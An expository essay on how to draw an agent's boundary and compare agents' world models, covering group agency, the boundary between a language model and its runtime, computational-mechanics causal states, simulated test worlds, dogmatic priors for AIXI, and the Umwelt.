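Frames differ in how well they predict. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so is a useful way to understand it, which he called the *intentional stance*. Saying that a broken thermostat "wants" 20° predicts no more than saying it is stuck at 20°, but it is hard to predict a chess player's moves without supposing that the player wants to win. The researchers themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide the choice of frame.

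The causal test also rules out some attributions. For example, the rock in the pipe fails it. The rock and the plumber who chose it pass as a single system, but that system is different from the rock alone.

The verdicts on individual conditions can also vary between frames without agency itself varying. A system that fails one condition in every frame isn't an agent in any of them, whatever the verdicts on the other conditions. To show that agency varies, the researchers need standards loose enough for a system to pass all the conditions in one frame and fail one of them in another. They can have such standards if every standard is allowed, which the realist denies. They acknowledge that they have neither a formal definition of a reference frame nor a proof.

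The realist has to concede that the usefulness of a frame depends on who is predicting. Dennett remarked that we can easily predict that someone will duck when we throw a brick, but never by tracing particles from the brick to the eye and signals from nerve to nerve. A being that could trace the particles wouldn't need to count agents at all. For predictors like us, though, what works limits the choice of frame, and in many cases there may be only one sensible answer.

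### Three ants or three paws

Groups are harder, because descriptions with one agent and with several may both work. Bosse and Treur (2006), in *Formal Interpretation of a Multi-Agent Society As a Single Agent*, worked out a case in detail. Three ants look for food on a network of locations joined by paths. An ant drops pheromone on each path it walks along. When it has to choose between paths, it observes how much pheromone each one holds and usually takes the path with more. If a path's pheromone level is $i$ and $k$ ants drop pheromone on it at once, the new level is

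$$i \times \text{decay} + k \times \text{increment}.$$

With a decay factor of 0.9 and an increment of 1, for example, one ant raises a level of 2 to 2.8.

The other description has a single creature with three paws, which it can move around the network independently. There is no pheromone. Instead, the creature has a belief about how relevant each path is. It updates the belief by the same formula when it observes paws on the path, and it sends its paws along the paths it believes more relevant. Bosse and Treur map each state of this creature to a state of the ant colony:

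| One creature with three paws | Three ants |
|---|---|
| It believes that a path has relevance $i$ | The path has pheromone level $i$ |
| A paw is at a location | An ant is at the location |
| It observes where the paw is | The ant observes where it is |
| It moves the paw | The ant walks |
| (No counterpart) | The ant observes the pheromone level |
| (No counterpart) | The ant drops pheromone |

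The mapping turns a belief inside one head into a chemical outside every ant. To support this, Bosse and Treur cite Clark and the philosopher David Chalmers, who hold that a process in the outside world is part of thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened in the head. Clark and Chalmers gave the example of a Scrabble player who rearranges the tiles to find a word.

But the mapping goes only one way. An ant has to observe the pheromone before it can respond, and nothing in the creature corresponds to that observation because its beliefs guide its paws directly. Nothing corresponds to dropping the pheromone either, because the creature just updates its belief. Bosse and Treur therefore call the mapping an isomorphic embedding in one direction. Three of the creature's sixteen rules each correspond to a pair of ant rules, because the ants need two steps where the creature needs one.

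The missing states matter when something goes wrong. Suppose one ant loses its sense of smell. It can no longer follow the pheromone on the path, though the other two ants still can. To match this, the creature would need a state in which it holds a belief that only two of its three paws can use, and it has no such state. A modeller could add an internal step in which each paw looks up the belief. The reverse mapping might then work, but the creature would be more like three ants.

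Describing the colony as one agent is legitimate, but it leaves out facts that the description with three ants includes. Some predictions carry over easily. For example, "some paw reaches the food" becomes "some ant reaches the food". Bosse and Treur leave for further work the question of whether everything that follows from the creature's rules has a counterpart that follows from the ants' rules.

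### Groups that can make promises

A group shouldn't be described as one agent merely because it can be. Pettit (2023) argues in *Five elements of group agency* that its members must also combine in pursuit of shared goals across varied scenarios. He says this takes five things: the group must pursue its purposes flexibly, its members must acquiesce, they must authorise a voice to speak for the group, they must construct what that voice says, and the group must be able to commit itself.

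Constructing a single voice for a group is difficult because majority votes can leave the group inconsistent even when every member is consistent. Suppose three directors agree that their firm should expand if and only if demand is high and the factory has room. One believes both, one believes only that demand is high, and one believes only that there is room. By two votes to one, the board holds that demand is high, that there is room, and that the firm should not expand. It needs a better procedure than a vote on each question before anyone can rely on what it says.

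Pettit's earlier *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014) describes two kinds of evidence that a system is an agent: how it deals with its impersonal surroundings and how it deals with other persons. He argues that in practice only the second kind can establish that a group is an agent. The groups we recognise as agents can all make contracts and commitments, and he regards them as agents in their own right, not as fronts for their members.

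The two robots at the cart fail Pettit's criteria from the start, because they push with the same probabilities whatever happens. If they could learn and shared the goal of moving the cart, they might be flexible enough, but they would still have no way to make a promise as a group. An ant colony would presumably fail for the same reason, which suggests that the criteria fit firms and states better than groups in general. A random crowd also fails. In an example from the philosopher John Searle, people in a park see that it is about to rain and run for shelter. Each person wants to stay dry, but nobody can speak for them all.

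Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how such a group could begin. On Pettit's theory, a set of individuals becomes an agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but it is hard to see how the set could undertake anything unless it were already an agent. Perhaps the individuals do the undertaking. Each can agree to follow a procedure, and the group can start to act once enough of them have agreed. This answer seems adequate for a firm with founders and a written constitution, but less clearly so for a group whose members started acting together without planning to.

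### Groups that keep themselves going

*Enactive* theorists, who explain minds by the way living things sustain themselves, require instead that an agent produce and maintain its own boundary. More exactly, it must consist of processes that sustain one another in a loop, each of which would run down if the others stopped. The roots, stem and leaves of a plant meet this condition. The plant also needs the sun, but the sun isn't part of it because the plant does nothing to sustain the sun.

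Barandiaran and colleagues, whose definition the argument from frames borrows, hold that an agent distinguishes itself from its environment whether or not anyone observes it. Their version of the boundary condition therefore contradicts the claim that an observer's choice of boundary is arbitrary.

One defender of the enactive view applies it to two people who agree to paint a house. They aren't a group agent, since either could finish the job alone. But if they start a firm in which one finds the customers and the other paints, each role depends on the other, so the firm would fail if either person stopped without being replaced. The firm may therefore count as an agent, and it could survive the replacement of both founders. If one founder leaves and the other takes on both jobs, only one person is at work.

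The robots don't form such a loop. If robot 1 broke down, robot 2 would still push with probability 0.7. Neither robot maintains itself either, so on this criterion there are no agents at the cart, which agrees with the causal test. But suppose that moving the cart brings both robots the fresh batteries they need to keep pushing. The resulting self-sustaining loop runs through the cart as well as the robots, so the individual would include the cart. In Searle's park, one person's running does nothing to sustain another's, so the crowd isn't an individual.

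The enactive criterion seems the most promising way to make the boundary a fact about the system, although somebody still has to decide what counts as a process. For example, someone who treats "running the firm" as one process will find no loop between finding customers and painting.

### Agents made of agents

A general theory would have to cover firms, colonies and perhaps single minds. Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, calls for a mathematical theory of agents composed of agents and sets three requirements. The whole and its parts must be the same type of object, which rules out a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract. The theory must be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts. It must also represent goals and beliefs. Kulveit considers Cartesian frames a good attempt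 in roughly this direction, but better suited to actions than to beliefs or goals. A frame can describe a firm and its employees as the same type of object, but it can't represent the firm's wish that the employees were more loyal.

Kulveit has no satisfactory account of what separates a composite agent from a mere collection, and for now asks whether it is useful to take the intentional stance towards the group. The post is a conversation with Claude, an AI model, which suggested that this test would include an ant colony and a corporation but exclude a random crowd, and Kulveit agreed.

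Treating the robots as a single agent does not help predict what they do. A team that wanted to move the cart would always push, but the cart moves on only 28% of turns. The probabilities 0.4 and 0.7 predict the robots as well as anything can. The crowd in the park is a harder case because "the crowd wants to stay dry" does predict where everybody will run. That description is useful only as shorthand for what each person wants, so the test should be whether treating the group as an agent adds anything to treating its members as agents.

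A reviewer of the post agreed that somebody should work out when a system of agents can count as one agent, but wasn't entirely convinced of the importance of hierarchy. The reviewer offered a toy model. A decision $d^*$ shows *intent* if some belief and some utility function would make it the only best choice. That is, $d^*$ must be the unique maximum over $d$ of

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim \zeta(d),\; o \sim G(d, w)}\,[u(o)],$$

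where $\zeta(d)$ is the believed probability of each state of the world if the agent decides $d$, $G$ is the process that produces the outcome $o$, and $u$ is the utility function. For a group, $d$ is the combination of all the members' decisions.

Suppose each of two players can choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin, and both toss. Considered together, they show no intent, because the utility of both tossing is the average over the four possible outcomes, so at least one pair of definite choices must do at least as well. But each player considered alone might have intent. A player may want the two results to match and believe that the other will answer heads with tails, tails with heads, and a toss with a toss. Choosing heads or tails then never produces a match, while tossing produces one half the time, so tossing is that player's only best choice.

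The robots come out the same way if each can always push, always hold or keep to its usual probabilities. The pair shows no intent, again because some definite pair of actions would do at least as well. Robot 1 alone might want the robots to do the same thing and expect robot 2 to oppose any definite action. Its usual policy then succeeds with probability

$$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.46,$$

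and its other options never succeed. So the model allows two agents at the cart and no team. But it also allows the crowd in the park to be an agent, because "everyone runs for shelter" is the only best choice for a utility function that gives 1 to that outcome and 0 to all others. Intent is too easy to find when any belief and any utility function will do. The reviewer called the model extremely simplistic and expected a full theory to need much more.

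### A language model and its software

A similar choice of boundary arises for some AI systems. A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers connect it to ordinary software, called the runtime, so that it can act. The runtime assembles the model's input text, stores its memory, runs the programs it calls, enforces permissions, and decides when to retry or stop. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "cut" for the line between the model and the runtime, which exchange only text and structured commands. The paper examines where control resides and doesn't try to count agents, but one can draw an agent's boundary either at that line or around the whole system.

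If the boundary is around the model alone, the agent's actions and observations are pieces of text, and the runtime belongs to the environment. If it is around the model and the runtime together, the actions include running a search or changing a file. Notes stored by the runtime are part of this wider agent's memory. For the narrower agent, they are part of the environment, and it can use them only when the runtime puts them back into its text, much as an ant has to observe the pheromone.

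According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, the same model can be reliable or surprisingly unstable depending on the runtime, and even a superficial change to the format of its instructions can alter its behaviour. A narrow boundary around the model makes this one agent in two environments, while a wide boundary that includes the runtime makes it two different agents. Both descriptions are valid, but an evaluator who confuses them may test the wide system and draw a conclusion about the narrow one. For example, a model may seem incapable of a task because the software around it is poor, and a small repair to that software may then produce a large improvement.

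The better frame depends on what is likely to change. A developer who is about to replace the model will want to draw the line at the model, while a customer who buys the whole product can usually ignore that line. The line can also matter less if developers train the model on the results of its own actions, because the model may learn when to stop or retry, which makes the runtime's rules for this less important.

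The runtime isn't a second agent if its rules are fixed, because the rules wouldn't adapt if their effects changed. But the choice of boundary can still affect the number of agents. Suppose a company uses one model in two products with different runtimes. Abel and colleagues identify an agent with its policy, so the narrow boundary gives one agent, while the wide boundary gives two if the products behave differently.

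## Agents with the same input and output channels

Once a modeller has decided that a system contains two agents, she can ask whether the same model would work for both. The simplest case is a pair of agents with the same interface, meaning the same sets of possible actions and observations.

Agents with the same interface have comparable hypotheses because they have the same possible histories, so any environment that one can consider is well formed for the other. For example, if a lift passenger has a theory of what the buttons do, a passenger in another lift with the same buttons and display can test that theory unchanged in their own lift. A chess program could not test it because it has no buttons to press.

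It may well be false. The two robots at the cart have the same interface and see the same camera readings, yet they need different models. Robot 1 pushes with probability 0.4 and robot 2 with probability 0.7, so both should expect the reading "moved" with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. They disagree once each takes its own action into account:

| Probability of "moved" | For robot 1 | For robot 2 |
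|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| If it pushes | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| If it holds | 0 | 0 |

Each robot's number after a push is just the other's rate of pushing, because each robot is part of the other's environment. If somebody loaded robot 2's model into robot 1, robot 1 would expect "moved" after 40% of its pushes and see it after 70%. The loss in predictive accuracy is

$$0.7 \log_2 \frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.3 \log_2 \frac{0.3}{0.6} \approx 0.27 \text{ bits per push,}$$

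so after 40 pushes the readings would typically favour the right model by more than a thousand to one.

Robot 1 could work out robot 2's number if it knew how the cart works, because 0.4 is robot 1's own rate of pushing. A model of robot 1's joint process includes that rate, but a model of its environment channel does not, since it takes robot 1's pushes as given.

### Shared symbols and shared wires

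Two thermostats of the same make in different houses have interfaces of the same type but share no physical channel. The robots are an intermediate case. They share one camera signal, but "push" means a movement of robot 1 in one model and of robot 2 in the other. The models therefore match on how often the cart moves but differ on what follows a push.

Suppose an engineer now connects both robots to a single motor, which pushes the cart whenever either robot requests it. The motor pushes with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.82. It affects the cart in the same way whichever robot sends the request, so one correct model of that effect works for both robots. But neither robot alone determines what the motor does, because the motor always pushes when robot 1 requests it and still pushes with probability 0.7 when robot 1 doesn't. To predict the results of its own requests, robot 1 has to model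 robot 2 and the rule that combines their requests. The cart receives only one stream of actions, and Abel and colleagues identify an agent with its policy, so by their definition there is one agent at this boundary.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows how badly decision-makers can do if they share an output channel and ignore one another. Several learning programs, called "advisors", each rate every action by the reward they expect for themselves. An aggregator adds up the ratings and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the system can do task 1, do task 2, or wait. Task 1 earns advisor 1 a reward of 1, and task 2 earns advisor 2 a reward of 1. Doing either task ends the run, and each turn of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9.

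Each advisor plans as if it will be in charge next turn, so it rates waiting at 0.9. Waiting therefore scores 1.8 in total, while each task scores only 1. The system waits, faces the same choice again, and so waits forever. Breaking ties at random wouldn't help, because there is no tie.

The remedy is for each advisor to predict the aggregator's choices. If advisor 2 expects the aggregator to choose task 1 next turn, it rates waiting at 0. The total for waiting drops to 0.9, so the system starts a task. Laroche and colleagues show that this planning leads to the best overall policy if every advisor sees the full situation. They also consider advisors that expect all future actions to be random. Such a system never freezes, but in a maze game it avoided the ghosts too much to collect fruit efficiently near them.

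Two agents can also use the same channels in opposite directions. If we ignore the cards in a poker game between Alice and Bob, each player's actions are the other's observations. A single table of probabilities therefore models both how Alice plays and the environment Bob faces.

Abel and colleagues put numbers on this symmetry. An agent's *empowerment* measures how much its actions influence its observations, and its *plasticity* measures how much its observations influence its actions. For a particular agent that acts first in each of $n$ turns, they are

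$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Mut}(A_{1:i};\, O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i=2}^{n} \text{Mut}(O_{1:i-1};\, A_i \mid A_{1:i-1}),$$

where $A_{1:i}$ stands for the first $i$ actions and $O_{1:i}$ for the first $i$ observations. Alice's empowerment always equals Bob's plasticity, and vice versa.

Robot 1's choices provide about 0.50 bits of information per turn about the camera's reading, and robot 2's provide about 0.18. Robot 1 has more influence because robot 2 usually pushes, so robot 1's choice usually determines whether the cart moves. Neither robot has plasticity, because both ignore the camera.

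Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero, which would exclude the robots, as the causal test did. But in a fully deterministic environment no agent has any plasticity, because its own past actions already determine everything it observes. A chess player would therefore stop being an agent when playing a perfectly predictable opponent. They suggest that measuring the influence of observations on an agent's limited memory, instead of on its actions, could avoid this problem.

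### Histories that lead to the same predictions

Predicting an environment, predicting an agent and predicting the two together are different problems, so each may have a different best model. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) work out the best models of the environment channel, the agent channel and the joint process. Their method comes from computational mechanics, which describes a process by the smallest set of states that predicts its future as well as its whole past does.

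The method sorts histories into classes called *causal states*. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same predictions, and the relevant predictions depend on the channel. Let $h$ and $h'$ be two histories, $a$ a sequence of future actions and $o$ a sequence of future observations. The histories are equivalent if, for every $a$ and $o$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{environment channel:}\quad & P(o \mid a, h) = P(o \mid a, h'),\\
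\text{agent channel:}\quad & P(a \mid o, h) = P(a \mid o, h'),\\
\text{joint process:}\quad & P(a, o \mid h) = P(a, o \mid h').
\end{aligned}$$

For the agent channel, the actions start one step later, because each action responds to an observation. The condition for the environment channel covers every sequence of actions, including those the agent would never take.

The current causal state, together with the next action and observation, determines the next causal state. No smaller set of states can summarise the past without losing predictive accuracy. The theory idealises by assuming that the interaction has an infinitely long past and unchanging statistics, and that two predictions count as the same only if they are exactly equal.

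For the robots at the cart, all three models have a single causal state, because nothing in the past affects what comes next. The two robots' environment models therefore have the same trivial transitions, but they aren't isomorphic, because they give different probabilities after a push.

Baltieri and colleagues use an example with more memory, which we can describe as a hidden coin. On each turn the agent either tosses the coin again or holds it as it is. A sensor then reports which face is up, and it is wrong with probability 0.1. (The researchers allow any error rate below one half.)

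After a toss and a reading of "heads", the coin shows heads with probability 0.9. If the agent holds and the sensor reports "heads" again, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1} \approx 0.988.$$

Each further "heads" reading multiplies the odds of heads by nine. The agent can hold as often as it likes, so it can reach infinitely many beliefs. If $p$ is the probability of heads, the next reading after a hold is "heads" with probability $0.1 + 0.8p$, so different beliefs always lead to different predictions. The environment channel therefore has infinitely many causal states, although the coin has only two sides.

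Now add a particular agent, a simple controller. It tosses the coin and then holds it once. If the reading after that hold is "heads", the controller holds once more before the next toss. Otherwise it tosses straight away. The agent channel has three causal states, one for each stage of this routine. The joint process has five:

| Joint state | Probability that the coin shows heads | Next action | Probability of the reading "heads" |
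|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to toss | Makes no difference | Toss | 0.5 |
| First hold, after "heads" | 0.9 | Hold | 0.82 |
| First hold, after "tails" | 0.1 | Hold | 0.18 |
| Second hold, after "heads", "heads" | 0.988 | Hold | 0.89 |
| Second hold, after "tails", "heads" | 0.5 | Hold | 0.5 |

The number is finite because the controller never holds more than twice in a row. When it is ready to toss, what it has learned about the coin no longer matters.

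Baltieri and colleagues show that there are at most as many joint states as pairs of an environment state and an agent state, provided that each pair contains everything in the past that bears on the joint future. Here the bound is useless because one set has three states and the other has infinitely many, so there are infinitely many pairs.

### Models of what the agent actually does

An agent that never holds more than twice may have no use for predictions about a hundred holds. Baltieri and colleagues therefore define a *support-restricted* environment model, which covers only the actions that the agent takes with some positive probability after each history. For those actions, the prediction comes from the joint process:

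$$P(o \mid a, h) = \frac{P(a, o \mid h)}{\sum_{o'} P(a, o' \mid h)}.$$

If someone asks about any other action, the model returns a special failure symbol and enters a failure state, which it never leaves.

Their main theorem is that the ordinary states of this restricted model are functions of the joint states. Every combination of next action and observation has the same probability after two histories that belong to the same joint state. If an action has total probability zero after one history, it does after the other too, so it fails after both. For any other action, the numerator and denominator above are the same for both histories, so the predictions are too. After the same action and observation, the two longer histories again belong to the same joint state, so the argument repeats for every later turn. The joint model also determines the restricted model's transitions. Only the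 failure state has to be added, so the restricted model has at most one more state than the joint model. The same holds for a restricted model of the agent, with actions and observations swapped.

In the coin example, the five joint states give five different restricted states, and the failure state makes six. The infinite environment model reduces to a small one because the agent's behaviour is simple.

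This translation works in only one direction. Suppose robot 1's probability of pushing alternated between 0.4 and 0.6 from turn to turn. Its joint process would have two states, but its restricted environment model would have only one ordinary state, because the cart would still move after 70% of its pushes. Nobody could recover the alternating probabilities from that one state.

The restricted states aren't simply a coarser version of the unrestricted ones. Compare two histories of the coin:

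- The agent tosses and reads "heads", then holds and reads "tails".
- The agent tosses and reads "tails", then holds and reads "heads".

The readings cancel out in both cases, so the coin shows heads with probability 0.5 and the unrestricted model has one state for both histories. But the controller always tosses after the first history and always holds after the second, so a question about holding has an answer only after the second. The restricted model therefore needs two states. These states differ because of the controller, not the coin, so a restricted "environment" model is partly a model of the agent.

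Two agents can therefore have different restricted models even when they share an interface and an environment. The table compares the controller with two other agents that use the same coin.

| Agent | Agent states | Joint states | Restricted environment states, including failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses, then holds once or twice | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Always tosses | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tosses or holds at random | 1 | Infinitely many | Infinitely many |

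The random agent has the simplest possible policy apart from always taking the same action, yet it needs the largest model because it will eventually try every finite sequence of actions.

Baltieri and colleagues advise people who look for world models inside trained AI systems to decide which channel a supposed world model belongs to before asking whether a system has learned it. A compact model learned from recorded behaviour may describe only the interaction that produced the records, and predict nothing useful about other actions. The advice seems sensible. Someone who looked for the coin's infinitely many belief states in a system trained only to predict the controller's records might find five and wrongly conclude that the system had learned badly.

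### Worlds that no agent could tell apart

In the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment, a computer feeds a brain the signals it would have received from a body, and the brain can't tell the difference. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, apply the idea to simulated worlds for testing AI systems. They look for simpler simulations that no system under test, however capable, could distinguish from the original. In the paper, a world model is any mechanism with internal states that produces observations in response to actions.

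Two such models are equivalent for every agent that uses the interface exactly when they have the same environment channel, meaning that every sequence of actions leads to the same observations with the same probabilities. Any given policy then produces the same joint process in both models. If the channels differ for some sequence of actions, an agent that tries that sequence often enough will notice the difference.

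Simulating robot 1's world can therefore take very little computation. A device that answers every hold with "not moved" and a random 70% of pushes with "moved" is equivalent to the cart, the camera and robot 2 together. No agent in robot 1's place could discover through this interface that the cart and the other robot were missing, so an interface doesn't reveal how many agents are on the other side of it.

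A weaker equivalence is enough for one particular agent, such as the lift passenger who never presses 5.

A simulation's designer can save memory by merging states that behave alike. Two states can be merged if, for every action, they give the same probability to each observation and to each merged group of states that might come next. Merging doesn't change the environment channel, but it doesn't always lead to the same final model.

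Two models can be equivalent for every agent even if neither model's states can be translated into the other's. The hidden coin is an example. One model of it has two states, heads and tails, while another has infinitely many, one for each belief that the readings could support. Both have the same environment channel, and neither has any states to merge. The face of the coin doesn't determine what somebody should believe after a given history, and the belief doesn't determine the face, so neither model's states are a function of the other's.

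Rosas and colleagues prove that this can't happen with *predictive* models, whose states contain no information about future observations beyond what the past provides. The coin's face fails this condition, because someone who could see it would predict better than someone with a perfect record of the readings. Beliefs based on the readings satisfy it, and so does a model that stores the entire history. After merging, every predictive model of a given environment channel is isomorphic to the one whose states are the channel's causal states.

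If two agents with the same environment channel each have an exact predictive model with no redundant states, their models must match. This is the strongest guarantee for agents that share an interface, but it also requires them to face the same channel and predict it correctly, including for actions they may never take. Models with hidden variables, such as the coin's face, can differ more, even when they fit the same data.

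### The same hypotheses with different weights

An agent that is still learning has no exact model, but two learners can start with the same hypotheses. AIXI weights each hypothesis by the length of its program, which depends on the universal machine that runs it, much as the length of ordinary code depends on the programming language. Two AIXIs with the same interface but different universal machines therefore have the same hypotheses with different weights. Both sets of weights are *universal priors*, meaning that they give every hypothesis in the class a positive weight.

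For prediction, the choice of machine makes a limited difference. Suppose a 100-bit program enables machine $V$ to run any program written for machine $U$. Every program for $U$ then has an equivalent for $V$ that is 100 bits longer, so the prior based on $V$ gives any data at least $2^{-100}$ times the probability that the prior based on $U$ gives. The same argument works in reverse with another constant. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, state the general result for two standard ways of constructing such a prior, $M$ and $\xi$:

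$$M(x) \le c_1\, \xi(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \xi(x) \le c_2\, M(x) \qquad \text{for all data } x.$$

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives $2^{-K(\rho)}$ as the constant for comparing $M$ with any single hypothesis $\rho$ in the class, where $K(\rho)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\rho$. As with the earlier bound for a mixture, a constant of $2^{-100}$ means that the total penalty of the predictor with the worse machine never exceeds the other's by more than 100 bits.

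There is no such guarantee for actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy $\pi$. They start with an ordinary universal prior $\xi$ and define an environment $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that $\xi$ predicts. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ gives it zero reward, and does so for ever. The new prior is

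$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number and rewards lie between 0 and 1. This is still a universal prior, since it contains every hypothesis in $\xi$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it never gives any data less than 1/200 of the probability that $\xi$ does.

Let $\pi$ be the policy of always holding, and suppose $\xi$ values this policy at 0.2. While the agent holds, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so no amount of experience changes their relative weights. The share of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 99%. The value of holding is still 0.2, because both parts of the prior agree about it. The value of pushing is at most

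$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \approx 0.0099,$$

even if $\xi$ expects pushing to bring the highest possible reward. So the agent holds, and it keeps holding as long as $\xi$ values this policy at more than 0.01. An agent with the prior $\xi$ might push at once. Until it does, the two agents agree exactly about what will follow a hold.

AIXI's guarantee of learning doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the policy the agent follows. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions but generally not of actions it never takes. In Baltieri and colleagues' terms, experience can correct the restricted model, but the dogma concerns what that model leaves out.

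A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform worse than guessing. Suppose an agent scores 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ is a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. A prior that is dogmatic about $\pi$ keeps AIXI's average score at one third.

For an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps, Leike and Hutter construct another bad prior, which in effect scrambles the agent's actions with $m$ random bits. The agent then expects the same results whatever it does, so every policy is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing resources, from taking any action.

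Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind these priors are unnatural, and one might argue that nobody would choose such a prior, but there is no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. An obvious idea is to allow only machines that can simulate a standard machine, and be simulated by it, with a short extra program. This limits the bias, but somebody still has to choose the standard machine.

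The Legg-Hutter measure, the usual measure of intelligence, also does not settle which of two agents has the better prior. It averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior, so the score depends on which universal prior is used. An AIXI with a suitably dogmatic prior can score close to the lowest possible value under another prior, although it gets the highest possible score under its own.

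The threat also depends on mistakes being permanent. If the agent knows it can always get from any situation to any other, and it is far-sighted enough, no single mistake can ruin its future. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent eventually learns to act optimally in this case. But a real agent can rarely rule out irreversible mistakes, and a prior that always gave them negligible weight would be dangerous in a different way.

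Extra exploration reduces the problem. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. However, Leike and Hutter warn that an agent that explores enough to learn to act well in every computable environment has to try actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It may also meet this standard by falling into a trap it can't escape, where acting as well as possible is easy.

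## Agents with different channels onto one world

Suppose two agents observe the same roll of a fair die through different sensors. Agent 1 sees whether the number is odd or even, and Agent 2 sees whether it is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). Neither agent can work out the other's reading from its own, because a low number may be odd or even, and an even number may be low or high. But two of the three high numbers are even, so learning that the number is high raises the probability that it is even from 1/2 to 2/3.

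Neither reading can therefore be translated into the other, although each is evidence about the other. Agents with the same interface can test each other's hypotheses on their own histories, but these two can't, because "high" isn't among agent 1's observations. They have to compare their models through the die.

### What an agent can tell apart

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the aspects of the world that an animal can perceive and affect. A bee and a person in the same meadow have different Umwelten. Ay and Löhr (2018), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, define the idea mathematically. They call a set of world states a *distinction* if the agent's internal state always determines whether the world is in that set. Agent 1 can make four distinctions: "even", "odd", and two trivial ones, the set of all faces and the empty set. Agent 2 can make "low", "high" and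 the same two trivial ones, so the agents share only the trivial distinctions.

Under the definition, an agent that can make two distinctions also counts as able to make their complements and combinations. Someone who read "even" on one sensor and "low" on the other could infer that the number was 2. Ay and Löhr point out that this inference is purely logical, and that nothing inside the agent has to draw it.

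Actions can add distinctions. Put the die in a machine with a button that turns it to the next number, with 6 followed by 1, and let one agent at a time use the machine. Agent 1's readings simply alternate, so it never learns more than whether the first number was odd or even. Agent 2 can identify the first number by pressing the button twice:

| First number | Agent 2's three readings |
|---|---|
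| 1 | low, low, low |
| 2 | low, low, high |
| 3 | low, high, high |
| 4 | high, high, high |
| 5 | high, high, low |
| 6 | high, low, low |

Agent 2 can now make all 64 possible distinctions among the six faces, including "even". This gives a translation from agent 2's model to agent 1's, but still none in the other direction.

Two world states are equivalent for an agent if every sequence of actions leads to the same readings with the same probabilities from either state. This is the test for causal states of the environment channel, applied to world states instead of histories. The agent's Umwelt is the set of distinctions it can make between states that are not equivalent. An agent that only watches can have a rich Umwelt, but one that acts without sensors has only the trivial distinctions, however large its effects, because it cannot observe them.

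An outsider who knows how the world works may draw finer distinctions than the agent can. In one of Ay and Löhr's examples, an agent watches a machine that shows 0 or 1 at random. In one state, the machine picks each number as it shows it. In another, it first moves at random to a state that always shows 0 or to one that always shows 1, so the next number is settled a step early. The outsider can distinguish these starting states, but the agent gets the same random readings from both. Ay and Löhr prove that, under some technical conditions, a simpler set of rules for the world predicts the same readings using only the agent's distinctions. They therefore leave the outsider's extra distinctions out of the Umwelt.

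### Two overlapping outer worlds

Ay and Löhr end by sketching how to treat two agents. Each has its own sensors, internal state and actuators, and both act on a common world. Agent 1's outer world consists of the common world plus agent 2's sensors, internal state and actuators, and the reverse holds for agent 2. The two outer worlds overlap, but neither contains the other, and any distinction that both agents can make must be about the common world.

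At the cart, both robots can tell whether it moved. If robot 1 has just pushed, it can also infer from the camera whether robot 2 pushed. Whether robot 2 pushed is a fact about robot 2's actuators, which aren't part of robot 2's outer world.

Probabilities can make two different distinctions match in practice. Suppose the die is loaded so that 2 and 5 never come up. Every low number that comes up is then odd, and every high number is even, so the agents can translate their readings in both directions. This translation depends on the die as well as the sensors, and it fails with a fair die. Ay and Löhr say that two distinctions can be treated as the same if their intersection has probability one. Taken literally, this covers only events that are certain to happen. The useful condition is that the probability of either holding without the other is zero.

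Two Umwelten will usually be similar but not identical, and the sketch has no measure of how similar they are. Ay and Löhr mention distance measures from probability theory that might work, but don't develop them. One simple possibility is to match each distinction with the other agent's closest one and measure how often the two differ. With a fair die, the closest match for "even" is "high", and they differ a third of the time, on 2 and 5.

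### The same physics with different bridges

A theory of the die, such as that each face comes up with probability 1/6, isn't enough to predict what an agent will see. Agent 1 also needs a rule such as "the reading is 'even' when 2, 4 or 6 is on top". A proposed rule that links physical states to an agent's inputs is called a *bridge hypothesis*. Agent 2 can have the same physics with a different bridge hypothesis. If each agent knows the other's bridge hypothesis, each can predict the other's readings. For example, after seeing "even", agent 1 knows that 2, 4 and 6 are equally likely, so agent 2 will see "high" with probability 2/3.

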